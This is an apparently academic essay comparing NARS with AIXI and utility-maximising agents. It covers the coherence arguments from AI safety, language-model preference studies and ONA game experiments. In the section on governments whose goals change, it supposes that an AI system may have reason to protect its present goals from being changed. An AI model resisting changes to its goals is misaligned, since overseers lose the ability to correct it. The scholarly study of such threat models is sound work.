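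Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, accepts that Lewis refuted the thesis but proposes that a rational person desires things to the extent of their expected goodness, a view consistent with decision theory. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* defends a version of desire as belief with several levels of goodness. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that Lewis's opponents could adopt causal decision theory, which values actions by what they cause, or reply that the refutation applies only to highly idealised agents. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that adopting causal decision theory is not an easy way to avoid the refutation. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, rejects the proof as unsound.

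Wang and Hammer don't discuss Lewis's proof. It appears not to apply to NARS, though this is an inference from the definitions of NAL that neither side has stated. The proof applies only to an agent that holds consistent probabilities and updates them by conditionalisation, and NARS does neither. A desire-value also depends on the evidence for "*A* implies *D*", which comes from what follows when *A* happens. The friend's report contains no such evidence, so it gives NARS no reason to change the desire-value of an open window. In this respect a desire-value behaves like Broome's expected goodness and unlike the probability of a separate fact about what is good.

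Hájek and Pettit, in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004), describe another way to avoid Lewis's result that may suit NARS. The result doesn't apply if what counts as good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind. In NARS, *D* summarises the system's current goals, so its meaning changes whenever those goals change.

Lewis derived a contradiction from requirements of consistency, and NARS avoids it partly by not meeting those requirements. The drawback is that not meeting them also allowed a trader to profit from NARS's judgements about Linda.

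Despite the name, Lewis could accept most of the design. The robot's beliefs about windows make an open window desirable only because a cool room already is, and that goal came from a user. Curiosity is harder to fit into his view. Wang and Hammer let the system turn important but uncertain beliefs into questions, and some questions into goals, which leads it to explore. A gap in the system's knowledge then produces a goal that no user entered. A follower of Hume would have to say that the designers built in a desire to know.

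## Is unlimited optimisation the right ideal to approximate?

NARS decides whether to open a window without reference to what an agent with unlimited computation would do. Hutter treats such an agent's choice as the standard for every finite system. He argues that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible" and says its major drawback is that it is incomputable.

Hutter also explains why AIXI is worth studying even though nobody can build it. Unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has defined exactly what problem a driving program has to solve. He offers AIXI as the missing definition and treats how much computation it needs as a separate matter.

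Wang and Hammer reject this separation. They hold that making the best decision with insufficient resources is a different problem from making it with sufficient resources, and needs a different solution. People direct their attention and forget things because their resources are limited. An agent with unlimited resources, such as AIXI, needs to do neither, so a designer who starts from AIXI learns nothing about how to do them well.

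Wang was blunter in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research organisation, at the time. Wang said that NARS does not approximate AIXI, and that AIXI is not even intelligent by his definition because it doesn't work under AIKR. Muehlhauser preferred to define intelligence as the efficient use of resources to achieve goals, which could cover both systems. Wang thought such a broad definition would support few interesting conclusions. Choosing a definition doesn't settle whether designers who aim at AIXI will build better finite systems.

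### How close a computer can get

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) propose that any ideal of a perfect agent must be *limit computable*. This means that some program can give a preliminary answer whenever we stop it, and its answers settle on the right one if it runs for long enough. They say an ideal that fails this test would be useless as a guide to practical research.

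AIXI is not limit computable, partly because of ties. If two actions have exactly the same expected reward, either is optimal, but a program that keeps refining its estimates can't establish that they are equal, because a difference might appear at the next decimal place. When the future is infinite, the usual formula for AIXI's expected reward causes a second problem by assuming that the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter solve the first problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and the second by defining future reward one step at a time. The modified agent is limit computable.

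This test is lenient because it only requires the program's answer to get close to the right one eventually, and nobody knows when that will happen. A robot that must act within ten seconds would get an answer with no way to tell whether more computing time would reverse it.

Hutter also designed a version with definite limits, AIXI*tl*. It considers every program of up to *l* bits and allows each one a time *t* per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates its own future reward. AIXI*tl* follows the program with the highest estimate among those it has proved never overestimate. Hutter claims that AIXI*tl* is more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits on time and length.

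AIXI*tl* beats programs that run for time *t*, but its own computation takes time of the order of *t* × 2^*l* in each cycle. If *t* is a thousandth of a second and *l* is 100 bits, the length of about 12 characters of text, each cycle takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ years, or nearly three billion times the age of the universe. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* also gives a set-up time that more than doubles with each extra bit in the permitted length of the proofs. Russell and Subramanian would not be satisfied with a factor as large as 2^*l*.

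In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) replaced both of AIXI's computationally demanding parts. Their agent samples possible futures instead of averaging over all of them. It predicts with context tree weighting, which averages over models in which the next bit depends on a limited number of recent bits. They describe this as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI and report encouraging results on small games with chance and hidden information.

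This is good evidence that AIXI can inspire a working design, but weaker evidence that the design shares AIXI's strengths, because the theorems about AIXI depend on considering every computable environment and planning exhaustively. If the agent needs to take account of an event further back than its models cover, more experience won't help.

### What a bad prior can do

Somebody must choose the universal computer that runs AIXI's programs, although Hutter calls AIXI unbiased because it has no parameters to adjust. That choice determines which programs are short and therefore which environments are probable under AIXI's prior. For pure prediction the choice matters little, because changing the computer changes the number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

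Their main example is the *dogmatic prior*. Suppose an agent can pull lever A, which gives an average reward of 0.1, or lever B, which gives 0.9. The prior gives about 99% probability to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent pulls A, but gives no reward ever again once it does anything else. The agent then expects a reward of about 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 from B and 0.1 from A, so it pulls A. Pulling A gives the same results in the normal world and the punishing one, so it never changes their relative probabilities, and the agent never finds out that B is better. It would try B only if the reward it expected from A fell to about 0.01 or less.

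The universal computer behind this prior needs only seven extra bits to run any program written for an ordinary one, so a small bias in what counts as simple can permanently determine the agent's behaviour. When the task is to predict bits, a dogmatic prior can limit AIXI to one correct answer in three, which is worse than guessing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXI*tl* from taking any action.

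These results weaken two claims about AIXI's optimality. In the class of all computable environments, AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other agent, because for any rival that might outdo an agent, some environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes the rival. AIXI has the highest Legg–Hutter score only if the score uses the same universal computer as AIXI. With a different computer, AIXI's score can be close to the lowest possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although they think it may still serve as a gold standard.

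A defender can reply that no sensible designer would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that these priors are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. BayesExp, an agent that does this, approaches the best possible average value whichever universal computer the designer chooses. But to do so, it must take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where no action makes any difference, because every action is then optimal.

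The results about priors don't give NARS an advantage, because its behaviour also depends on its evidence constant *k*, its hand-made budget rules and its early experience. They show only that a designer with unlimited computation would still have to make similar choices.

### Is the simpler hypothesis more probable?

AIXI gives shorter programs higher probabilities, following Solomonoff's interpretation of Occam's razor. Wang and Hammer also prefer simple hypotheses, but their reason is that simple hypotheses take fewer resources to use. In NARS, simplicity can therefore affect how much attention a hypothesis gets, but not its truth-value.

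The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits both the rule "add 2", which predicts 10, and the long formula from Legg and Hutter's puzzle, which predicts 58. Suppose the shortest programs for these rules take 10 and 20 bits. Solomonoff's weights then make the first rule 1,024 times as probable as the second, so an agent that considered only these two rules would pay up to 99.9 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next number is 10. On Wang's view, however, the four numbers support both rules equally. A system built on this view would probably also answer 10, because "add 2" is easier to find and use, but it would have no reason to be so confident.

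Solomonoff's defenders have a mathematical argument for some bias of this kind. There are infinitely many possible programs, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses can't add up to more than 1. At most 1,000 hypotheses can have a probability of one in a thousand or more, so nearly all long programs must be very improbable. This argument applies to any reasoner that spreads its belief over every program. But it doesn't determine how fast the probabilities should fall or which programming language should measure length, and the dogmatic prior shows how much the language can matter. The argument doesn't apply to NARS, because NARS assigns no value to hypotheses it hasn't formed.

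The two views can lead to similar behaviour in practice, because a hypothesis that NARS never reaches has about as little effect on decisions as one to which AIXI assigns almost no probability. They differ most when a system has to make decisions from little data. If simple rules are more common in its world, a learner that uses Solomonoff's weights will do better because it favours those rules.

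### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI acts on its environment, but nothing in the environment can alter its program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game. A real machine is part of the world it acts on. None of AIXI's hypotheses can represent a world that contains AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers.

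The most direct repair is to use a single universal distribution to predict the agent's actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call this *joint AIXI* and study it in a simple environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the next reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the predictions never converge to this rule. An adversary chooses the actions in the proof, so it doesn't establish that joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the method can learn any deterministic environment.

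Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of *reflective AIXI*. It relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. This puts the agent on the same level of computability as the environments it considers, so it can reason about worlds that contain agents like itself. One such oracle is limit computable, which makes reflective AIXI easier to approximate than the original has been shown to be. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, which they call its main limitation and a serious one.

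*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) develops agents that are uncertain about their own future actions as well as about the rest of the world. This can change what such an agent does when it meets a copy of itself. Suppose each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own will defect, because defecting gives it more points whatever the other does. But an agent that expects its copy to choose as it does will cooperate, because it expects 3 points from cooperating and only 1 from defecting.

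Predicting one's own actions can also make dogmatic beliefs harder to escape. The agent may treat departing from its usual behaviour as evidence that it lives in a bad world. It then never departs from that behaviour, so it never corrects the belief.

Two other results in the paper bear on the dispute with Wang. In the first, Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead may never reach the behaviour that is best by its own beliefs, even if the true world is among its hypotheses and it has unlimited experience. They can prove that the agent converges on this behaviour if it plans further ahead as time passes. Cutting an ideal procedure short can therefore cause a permanent error, not just a small loss.

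The other result is that explicit reasoning would add nothing to the ideal agent's predictions, because they are already perfect given its evidence. For an imperfect model, the extra computation in reasoning can bring predictions closer to the ideal. This explains why thinking is useful on Hutter's side, but a designer still needs a way to decide which thought a machine should have first when it has time for only a few.

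### Ten options out of a thousand

An example shows what can go wrong when a designer shortens the ideal procedure. Suppose an agent must choose one of 1,000 options whose values are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1. An agent with unlimited time examines them all and expects the best to be worth 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. Another agent has time to examine only ten. If it copies the ideal procedure as far as it can, it picks the best of those ten and expects 10/11, or about 0.91.

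Now suppose the finite agent remembers an option worth 0.95. Using it takes no search and gives a better result on average than the shortened search, which finds something better than 0.95 only about 40% of the time. Searching has the higher expected value only if the agent has time to examine at least 20 options, so with less time the agent does better to rely on habit.

Wang's objection to copying the ideal is correct here. The ideal agent chooses by examining everything, so its procedure doesn't show that memory would be useful. But the objection doesn't apply to using the ideal to measure results. The remembered option falls short of the ideal's 0.999 by about 0.05 and the search by 0.09, so the agent with the habit comes closer.

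Defenders of bounded optimality can reply that the comparison also relies on a scale of value, since nobody could say that habit beats search without the numbers 0.95 and 0.91. They would also find a better program than either. If remembering takes no time, the agent can examine ten options and fall back on the remembered one when none of them is better, which gives an expected value of about 0.96.

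Wang can answer that this calculation depends on knowing how the values are distributed. If the new options' values were spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, the best of ten would be worth about 0.99 on average, and searching would be better than relying on habit. The remembered option might also no longer be worth 0.95 if conditions had changed since the agent last used it. A designer who knows these facts can choose the best program in advance, but under AIKR neither the designer nor the system knows them.

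### What it means for NARS to do its best

If NARS doesn't approximate an ideal agent, its designers need another standard to support the claim that it does as well as its resources allow. In the dialogue, Wang offers "relative rationality", which means that a system uses its available knowledge and resources as fully as it can.

This standard evaluates a decision based on the information the system had and what it had time to do. It explains why a decision can be reasonable and still turn out badly. It doesn't require knowing the environment in advance.

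But the standard is too weak to show which design is better. Suppose two versions of NARS each make 100 inferences before a deadline, one selecting them by priority and the other at random. Both use all the available time, but the first will probably give better answers. Showing that its answers are better requires a measure of success.

Wang and colleagues set the NARS control mechanism a measurable aim, total progress weighted by priority. A defender of utility functions will recognise this as a sum to be maximised. It differs from a conventional utility function because the system sets the priorities itself and keeps changing them. NARS therefore needs some scale of success, even if no single scale stays fixed while it runs.

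This narrows the disagreement with Russell and Subramanian. They can compare two programs before either runs, as long as they have a utility function and probabilities for the environments. Wang denies that a designer of a general system has either. He can still run both versions and compare their progress, but the result applies only to the tasks they encountered.

### Learning that never finishes

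Some reinforcement-learning researchers have moved towards Wang's view of learning without giving up reward. Abel and colleagues criticise their field for treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. A backgammon program, for example, can stop learning once it plays well enough. They propose treating learning as adaptation and studying agents that keep improving. They also complain that the field has standard models of environments but none of agents, which makes it hard to study how limited resources affect agents in general.

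*Continual reinforcement learning* is the study of agents that never stop learning. One motive for it is the *big world hypothesis*, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024. It holds that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent. The agent can't store the right action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them. The hypothesis resembles AIKR, but it starts from the agent's size relative to its world, and Wang also requires the system to accept tasks nobody foresaw.

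A small agent may need to keep learning even when the world follows a fixed rule. Suppose an option's value alternates between 0.9 for 100 days and 0.3 for 100 days. An agent that can store only one number might settle on the long-run average of 0.6, and would then be wrong by 0.3 every day. If it stores yesterday's value instead, it is wrong only on the day of a change, by 0.6, which averages 0.006 a day. An agent with more memory could learn the 200-day cycle and make no errors, so the small agent has to keep adapting because of its own limits.

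Abel and colleagues leave open how to evaluate agents when no optimal solution can be found. One objective they list, average reward over a long period, would let researchers compare two finite agents without knowing what an unlimited one would do. They want researchers to consider other ways of describing goals alongside reward maximisation. Wang also views learning as adaptation, but he goes further by letting experience change the goals by which the system judges its success.

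## Does competence push a system towards a fixed utility function?

According to an influential argument in AI safety, highly capable systems won't let experience change their goals the way NARS does, because a system whose choices fit no single utility function wastes resources that a competent system would keep. This prediction about machines rests on the same sure losses that are cited in defence of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

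### From sure losses to a forecast

Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed early versions of the argument. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), restates it as three claims:

- A trader can lead any agent that violates one of the four axioms into a guaranteed loss.
- Highly capable AI systems will not be open to such losses.
- Knowing that a system acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

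If the claims about traders and capable systems are true, capable systems will satisfy the axioms and, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, act as if they maximise expected utility. Without the claim about prediction, this conclusion would be of little use. The argument is only about behaviour, so a system could fit the forecast without storing a utility function.

Bales rejects all three claims as stated but thinks that weaker versions survive.

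### Not every violation leads to a sure loss

Cyclic preferences expose an agent to a money pump, and violations of independence expose it to a similar trap. Nobody has found such a trap for violations of continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but always takes B over a gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. Bales shows that this agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. This looks odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss, because the agent gets a lower risk of C for its penny.

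A capable system may not avoid this pattern either. A machine built to prevent suffering might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad and give up something to reduce even a tiny chance of it. A swindler who promised it an infinite benefit for £100 would still have to convince it that he was honest and that it had no better use for the money. Defenders can keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, an option Bales takes seriously, or use a mathematical model that doesn't require it.

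Completeness matters more to the dispute, because an agent that leaves some options unranked has no single scale of value.

### An agent with a gap in its preferences

Suppose an agent can get a week in the mountains (A), the same week with €50 of spending money (A+), or a week by the sea (B). It prefers A+ to A but ranks B neither above nor below either of them. This is different from indifference. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, it would prefer A+ to B because of the extra €50. It doesn't, because it has no rate at which to exchange mountains for sea.

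No utility function fits these preferences. If B had the same number as A, it would have a lower number than A+, and if B had a different number from A, the agent would prefer one of them. Two scales together do fit, provided that the agent prefers one option to another only when both scales agree:

| Option | Scale that favours mountains | Scale that favours the sea |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 11 | 7 |
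| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 10 |

A trader can try to exploit the gap by offering B to an agent that has A+. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again for the same reason. It now has A, which it likes less than the A+ it started with. An agent that tosses a coin whenever it has no preference will make both trades a quarter of the time, for an average loss of €12.50.

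The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whom Bales cites, argues that the possibility of this kind of exploitation can't establish that AI systems will have complete preferences. The agent can avoid the loss without completing its preferences by never taking an option it considers worse than one it has turned down. Once it has given up A+ for B, it refuses A and keeps B, which it doesn't consider worse than A+.

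If the agent's preferences are transitive, following the rule never makes it pass up an improvement. Suppose it holds Y and has to refuse a better option X, because X is worse than some Z that it turned down earlier. Then Z is also better than Y, so the agent must already have made a mistake, either by accepting Y after turning down Z or by refusing Z while it held Y.

The rule prevents losses but not missed gains. An agent that holds A might refuse B and never learn that the trader would have exchanged B for A+. If the agent knows the offers in advance, it can avoid missing such gains by comparing whole sequences of trades and rejecting any whose outcome is worse than another's.

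### Memory, training and average losses

One objection to the rule is that it makes choices depend on the past. An agent that gave up A+ for B will refuse A, while an identical agent that started with B may accept it, although both hold the same thing and face the same offer. If only the consequences of a choice matter, this difference is hard to justify. But the forecast is about what machines will do, and a machine can follow the rule if it can remember what it turned down. That may be hard for a system with little memory. NARS, for example, deletes low-priority items, so it could forget that it had turned down A+.

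The rule also makes the gap hard to see from outside. An observer who watches the agent exchange A+ for B and then refuse A can describe it with an ordinary utility function that puts B at the top, and would have to restart the agent with a different history to find the gap. This may be why Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for his purpose, which is to model how an AI system behaves. Thornley asks whether the system will decide by maximising expected utility.

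Training may remove such gaps even if nobody exploits them. Reinforcement learning scores each outcome with a single number, so it ranks every pair of outcomes. If A+ gets more reward than A, B can't get the same reward as both. Training then pushes the system towards whichever option gets more reward, whether or not the designer intended to rank mountains against the sea. This is a stronger reason to expect complete preferences than the trader is, but it applies only to choices that training covers, so options the system never had to choose between may remain unranked.

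Defenders can also argue that a loss needn't be guaranteed, since competition and training also penalise losses that occur only some of the time, like the one above that averages €12.50. However, the agent can eliminate that loss either by ranking all the options or by remembering what it turned down, so the pressure to avoid losses doesn't by itself favour a utility function.

### What immunity is worth

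Developers work hard to make their systems competent, customers drop the weaker ones, and AI systems increasingly help improve their successors. Bales accepts that all this will probably make AI systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be, but he doubts that it will make them impossible to exploit.

His reason is that immunity to money pumps has limited benefits. To run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and own the right goods. Swindlers more often rely on false information, threats or superior knowledge, which work just as well against an agent that satisfies every axiom.

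Immunity also has drawbacks. It takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as a better understanding of financial markets. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world is intractable, so a real system can only approximate it. An AI system that designs its own successor may also not want the successor to have consistent preferences. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor has to lack one of these preferences. The successor might prefer A to C and pay to exchange C for A, which the present system regards as paying to become worse off.

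The benefit of coherence depends on how often an agent would lose without it. Suppose one decision in 1,000 leads an agent into a cycle that loses it 3 units. The average loss is 0.003 units per decision, so a consistency check that uses 0.01 units per decision isn't worth making. If a rival discovers the cycle and triggers it in one decision out of ten, the average loss rises to 0.3 units and the check is well worth making. This supports the weaker claim, which Bales is willing to accept, that pressure pushes AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk.

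Company boards show that inconsistency can survive competition. Suppose one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards keep using majority votes in highly competitive markets, presumably because such cycles seldom do them much harm or because voting has other advantages. Bales offers the example only as suggestive, and a single machine may not have separate aims within it, as a board does.

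His other example, elected governments, bears directly on NARS. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. A trader who sold each government the exchange it wanted would collect three fees and leave the country where it started, yet each exchange would have suited the aims of the government that made it. In the same way, a system whose goals change can have consistent preferences at every moment and still pay for a series of exchanges that leaves it where it began. The axioms apply to preferences at one time, so they give it no reason to keep the same utility function tomorrow. A system may have a separate reason to protect its present goals, since changing them would make them harder to achieve.

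### A description that fits any behaviour

Even a falling stone maximises some utility function, and Rohin Shah turns the same idea against the forecast in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). For any agent, he defines a utility function over histories and actions:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent maximises this function perfectly, whatever it does. The agent might be a robot that only twitches, or a program that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A. Neither pursues a goal in the ordinary sense, and a trader has no obvious way to exploit either. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

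This seems to contradict the money pump argument, which depends on there being behaviour that no utility function fits. But whether a utility function fits depends on what counts as an outcome. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. If outcomes are only the food and money the agent ends up with, it has wasted three pennies. But if outcomes include times, the agent may want a banana at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that, in which case it has paid for what it wanted.

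The forecast therefore rules out no behaviour if outcomes are whole histories, because every agent then counts as coherent. If outcomes are states of the world at a given time, it does rule out some behaviour, but its defenders need evidence that AI systems will care about such states, and the axioms don't provide it.

Goal-directedness may have a source other than competence. Shah expects that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function has to be fairly simple for a machine to store it, and simple functions tend to describe recognisable goals. He disputes the inference from intelligence to goals, which he distinguishes from the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems. A developer who rewards a chess program only for winning gives it no incentive to value a particular sequence of moves for its own sake. Grace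 (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence pushes systems towards consistently promoting certain outcomes. Whether it does depends on how developers train AI systems and what those systems come to value, so measurements of trained models are relevant.

### Preferences in language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model pairs of outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question with the outcomes in both orders to estimate the probability that the model would choose one over the other.

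To these probabilities they fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of an outcome varies around a mean μ with a spread σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. With means of 2 and 1 and a σ² of 0.5 for each outcome, for example, the language model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fitting, the more coherent the preferences.

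The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a model that answered at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as those of an election result. In small scenarios where one state made another more likely, they valued the first state as a means to the second. This pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues made the probabilities unrealistic, so the models were not just reacting to how pleasant each state sounded.

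These results are good evidence that the answers have a structure, but weaker evidence that the preferences are complete, because the models were not allowed to decline to rank a pair. The fitted model can also treat a missing preference as noise. Suppose A+ has a mean of 1, A a mean of 0, and both a spread of 0.3, while B has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 5. The formula then predicts that the language model chooses A+ over A 99% of the time, but chooses almost at random when B is an option, picking A+ over B 54% of the time and A over B 46% of the time. An agent that preferred A+ to A but did not rank B against either, and so picked at random, would give much the same answers.

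Asking in both orders hides another kind of instability. A model that always answers "A", whichever outcome comes first, appears to choose each outcome half the time. The analysis records this as indifference, even though the model reverses its choice whenever the order changes. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that framing affects the answers, so they average over framings. Averages can be orderly even if individual answers depend heavily on the wording, so a study of stability would need to report, before any averaging, how often a model changes its answer.

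One of their findings counts against coherence over time. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. The answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, closely fitted *hyperbolic discounting*, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly, and this pattern fitted larger models better. For example, an agent that values a sum by dividing it by 1 + 0.1 × the delay in months prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, which it values at $923. If both payments are a year further away, it values the $1,000 at $455 and the $1,200 at $480, so it prefers to wait. If it applies the same formula afresh each month, it will change its mind within the year, and a trader could charge it to switch to the $1,200 and later to switch back. The experiment always included an immediate payment, so it didn't test whether the models would reverse their choices like this.

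### Errors that point in no direction

A system that competently pursued the wrong goal would make similar errors every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by giving models the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance* measures how much the answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 20. A model that always outputs 24 has a squared error of 16, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 16 half the time and 24 the other half also has a squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so its error-incoherence is 1.

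Error-incoherence, the share of total error due to variance, can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, the total error falls from 13 to 4, but error-incoherence rises from 0.31 to 0.75.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and for programming they recorded which tests each solution passed.

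Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, since harder questions take longer, so the answers to each question were split at the median amount of reasoning, or the median number of actions for the programming tasks. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same.

The effect of model size was less uniform. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors overall. Combining several answers or giving a model a larger reasoning budget reduced error-incoherence, so random failures depend partly on how people use a model.

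Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their data support this for the kinds of task they tested, but bias and variance are imperfect signs of goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may simply have learnt a false fact. An agent with a stable harmful goal could also fail in different ways on different attempts because it lacks the skill to achieve that goal.

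This is also why the results are compatible with those of *Utility Engineering*. A model can rank outcomes consistently and still act erratically. If it knows which result it prefers but has a 2% chance of a serious slip at each step, it will complete a 50-step task only 36% of the time, and its failures will occur at different steps. It will rarely slip when answering a short question about which outcome is better, because answering takes very few steps.

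### From stated choices to conduct

Mazeika and colleagues mainly asked models what they prefer instead of observing choices with real consequences. The answers can predict how a model will answer similar questions, and they can reveal patterns that a direct question misses. For instance, they calculated from many comparisons between numbers of lives that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one in Japan. The same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. Neither method shows what the model would do if it were allocating medical supplies.

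To get closer to testing conduct, they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The ranking therefore carries over to a different form of answer, but that answer is still a statement about an imagined situation. They also found that they could estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity using simple statistical tools. The information is therefore present inside the model, but it may play no part in the model's decisions.

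A more direct test would give a model a long task in which it could bring about one of the outcomes it had ranked, but only by doing the task less well. If its ranking predicted its choices across many such tasks, however they were worded, that would be good evidence that a utility function describes its behaviour, but not that the function is fixed. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political preferences changed even in scenarios the training had not covered.

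## What experiments show about performance

Consistent preferences don't guarantee good performance. The third question in the dispute is which kind of system does better at actual tasks when time and data are short. Most tests of NARS have compared ONA, the version built for practical use, with simple reinforcement learners.

### ONA against a Q-learner

Hammer compared ONA with *Q-learning*, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. A basic Q-learner keeps a table with an entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every action *a* in every state *s*. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the learner receives a reward *r*, observes the next state *s*′ and corrects the entry:

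*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the next state. If α is 0.1 and no later rewards follow, an entry that starts at 0 rises to 0.1 after one reward of 1 and to 0.19 after a second. Hammer's Q-learner also passed part of each correction back to earlier actions.

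Both systems received the same short descriptions of the situation, such as "enemy left" or "enemy aligned". After a success, the Q-learner received a reward of 1 and ONA received an event that matched its goal. ONA can choose not to act, so Hammer gave the Q-learner an extra action that did nothing. Each system played each game ten times, for 10,000 steps each time.

| Game | Measure of success | ONA | Q-learner |
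|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong with a stop action | share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a stop action | share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid robot | food items collected | 91 | 87 |

Most of these differences are small, and Hammer's table has no measure of how much the runs varied. The grid-robot result is also uncertain, because Hammer writes that the Q-learner had a slight lead by the end, but ONA is ahead in the table of final results.

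### Why Pong differed

The only clear difference between the two systems was in Pong with a stop action. In this game, once a command sets the bat moving, it keeps moving until another command changes its direction or stops it. The systems could observe whether the ball was to the left of the bat, to its right or level with it, but not how the bat was moving.

Suppose the ball is to the left and the system does nothing. A bat that is already moving left may reach the ball, while a stationary bat will miss it. The Q-learner has one table entry for both cases, so it can store only an average. Q-learning assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. The bat's hidden velocity violates this assumption. ONA doesn't rely on this assumption, and in seven of its ten runs it learned to stop the bat when level with the ball,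 which the Q-learner consistently failed to learn.

To check this explanation, Hammer removed the stop action, and the Q-learner caught up with ONA, hitting 97% of the balls. But if nothing else changed, as Hammer reports, the bat's velocity was still hidden. Both systems did better without the stop action, although in the full game they could have ignored it and played the same way. The extra action therefore hurt the Q-learner more than it hurt ONA, but the experiment doesn't establish that hidden velocity was the reason.

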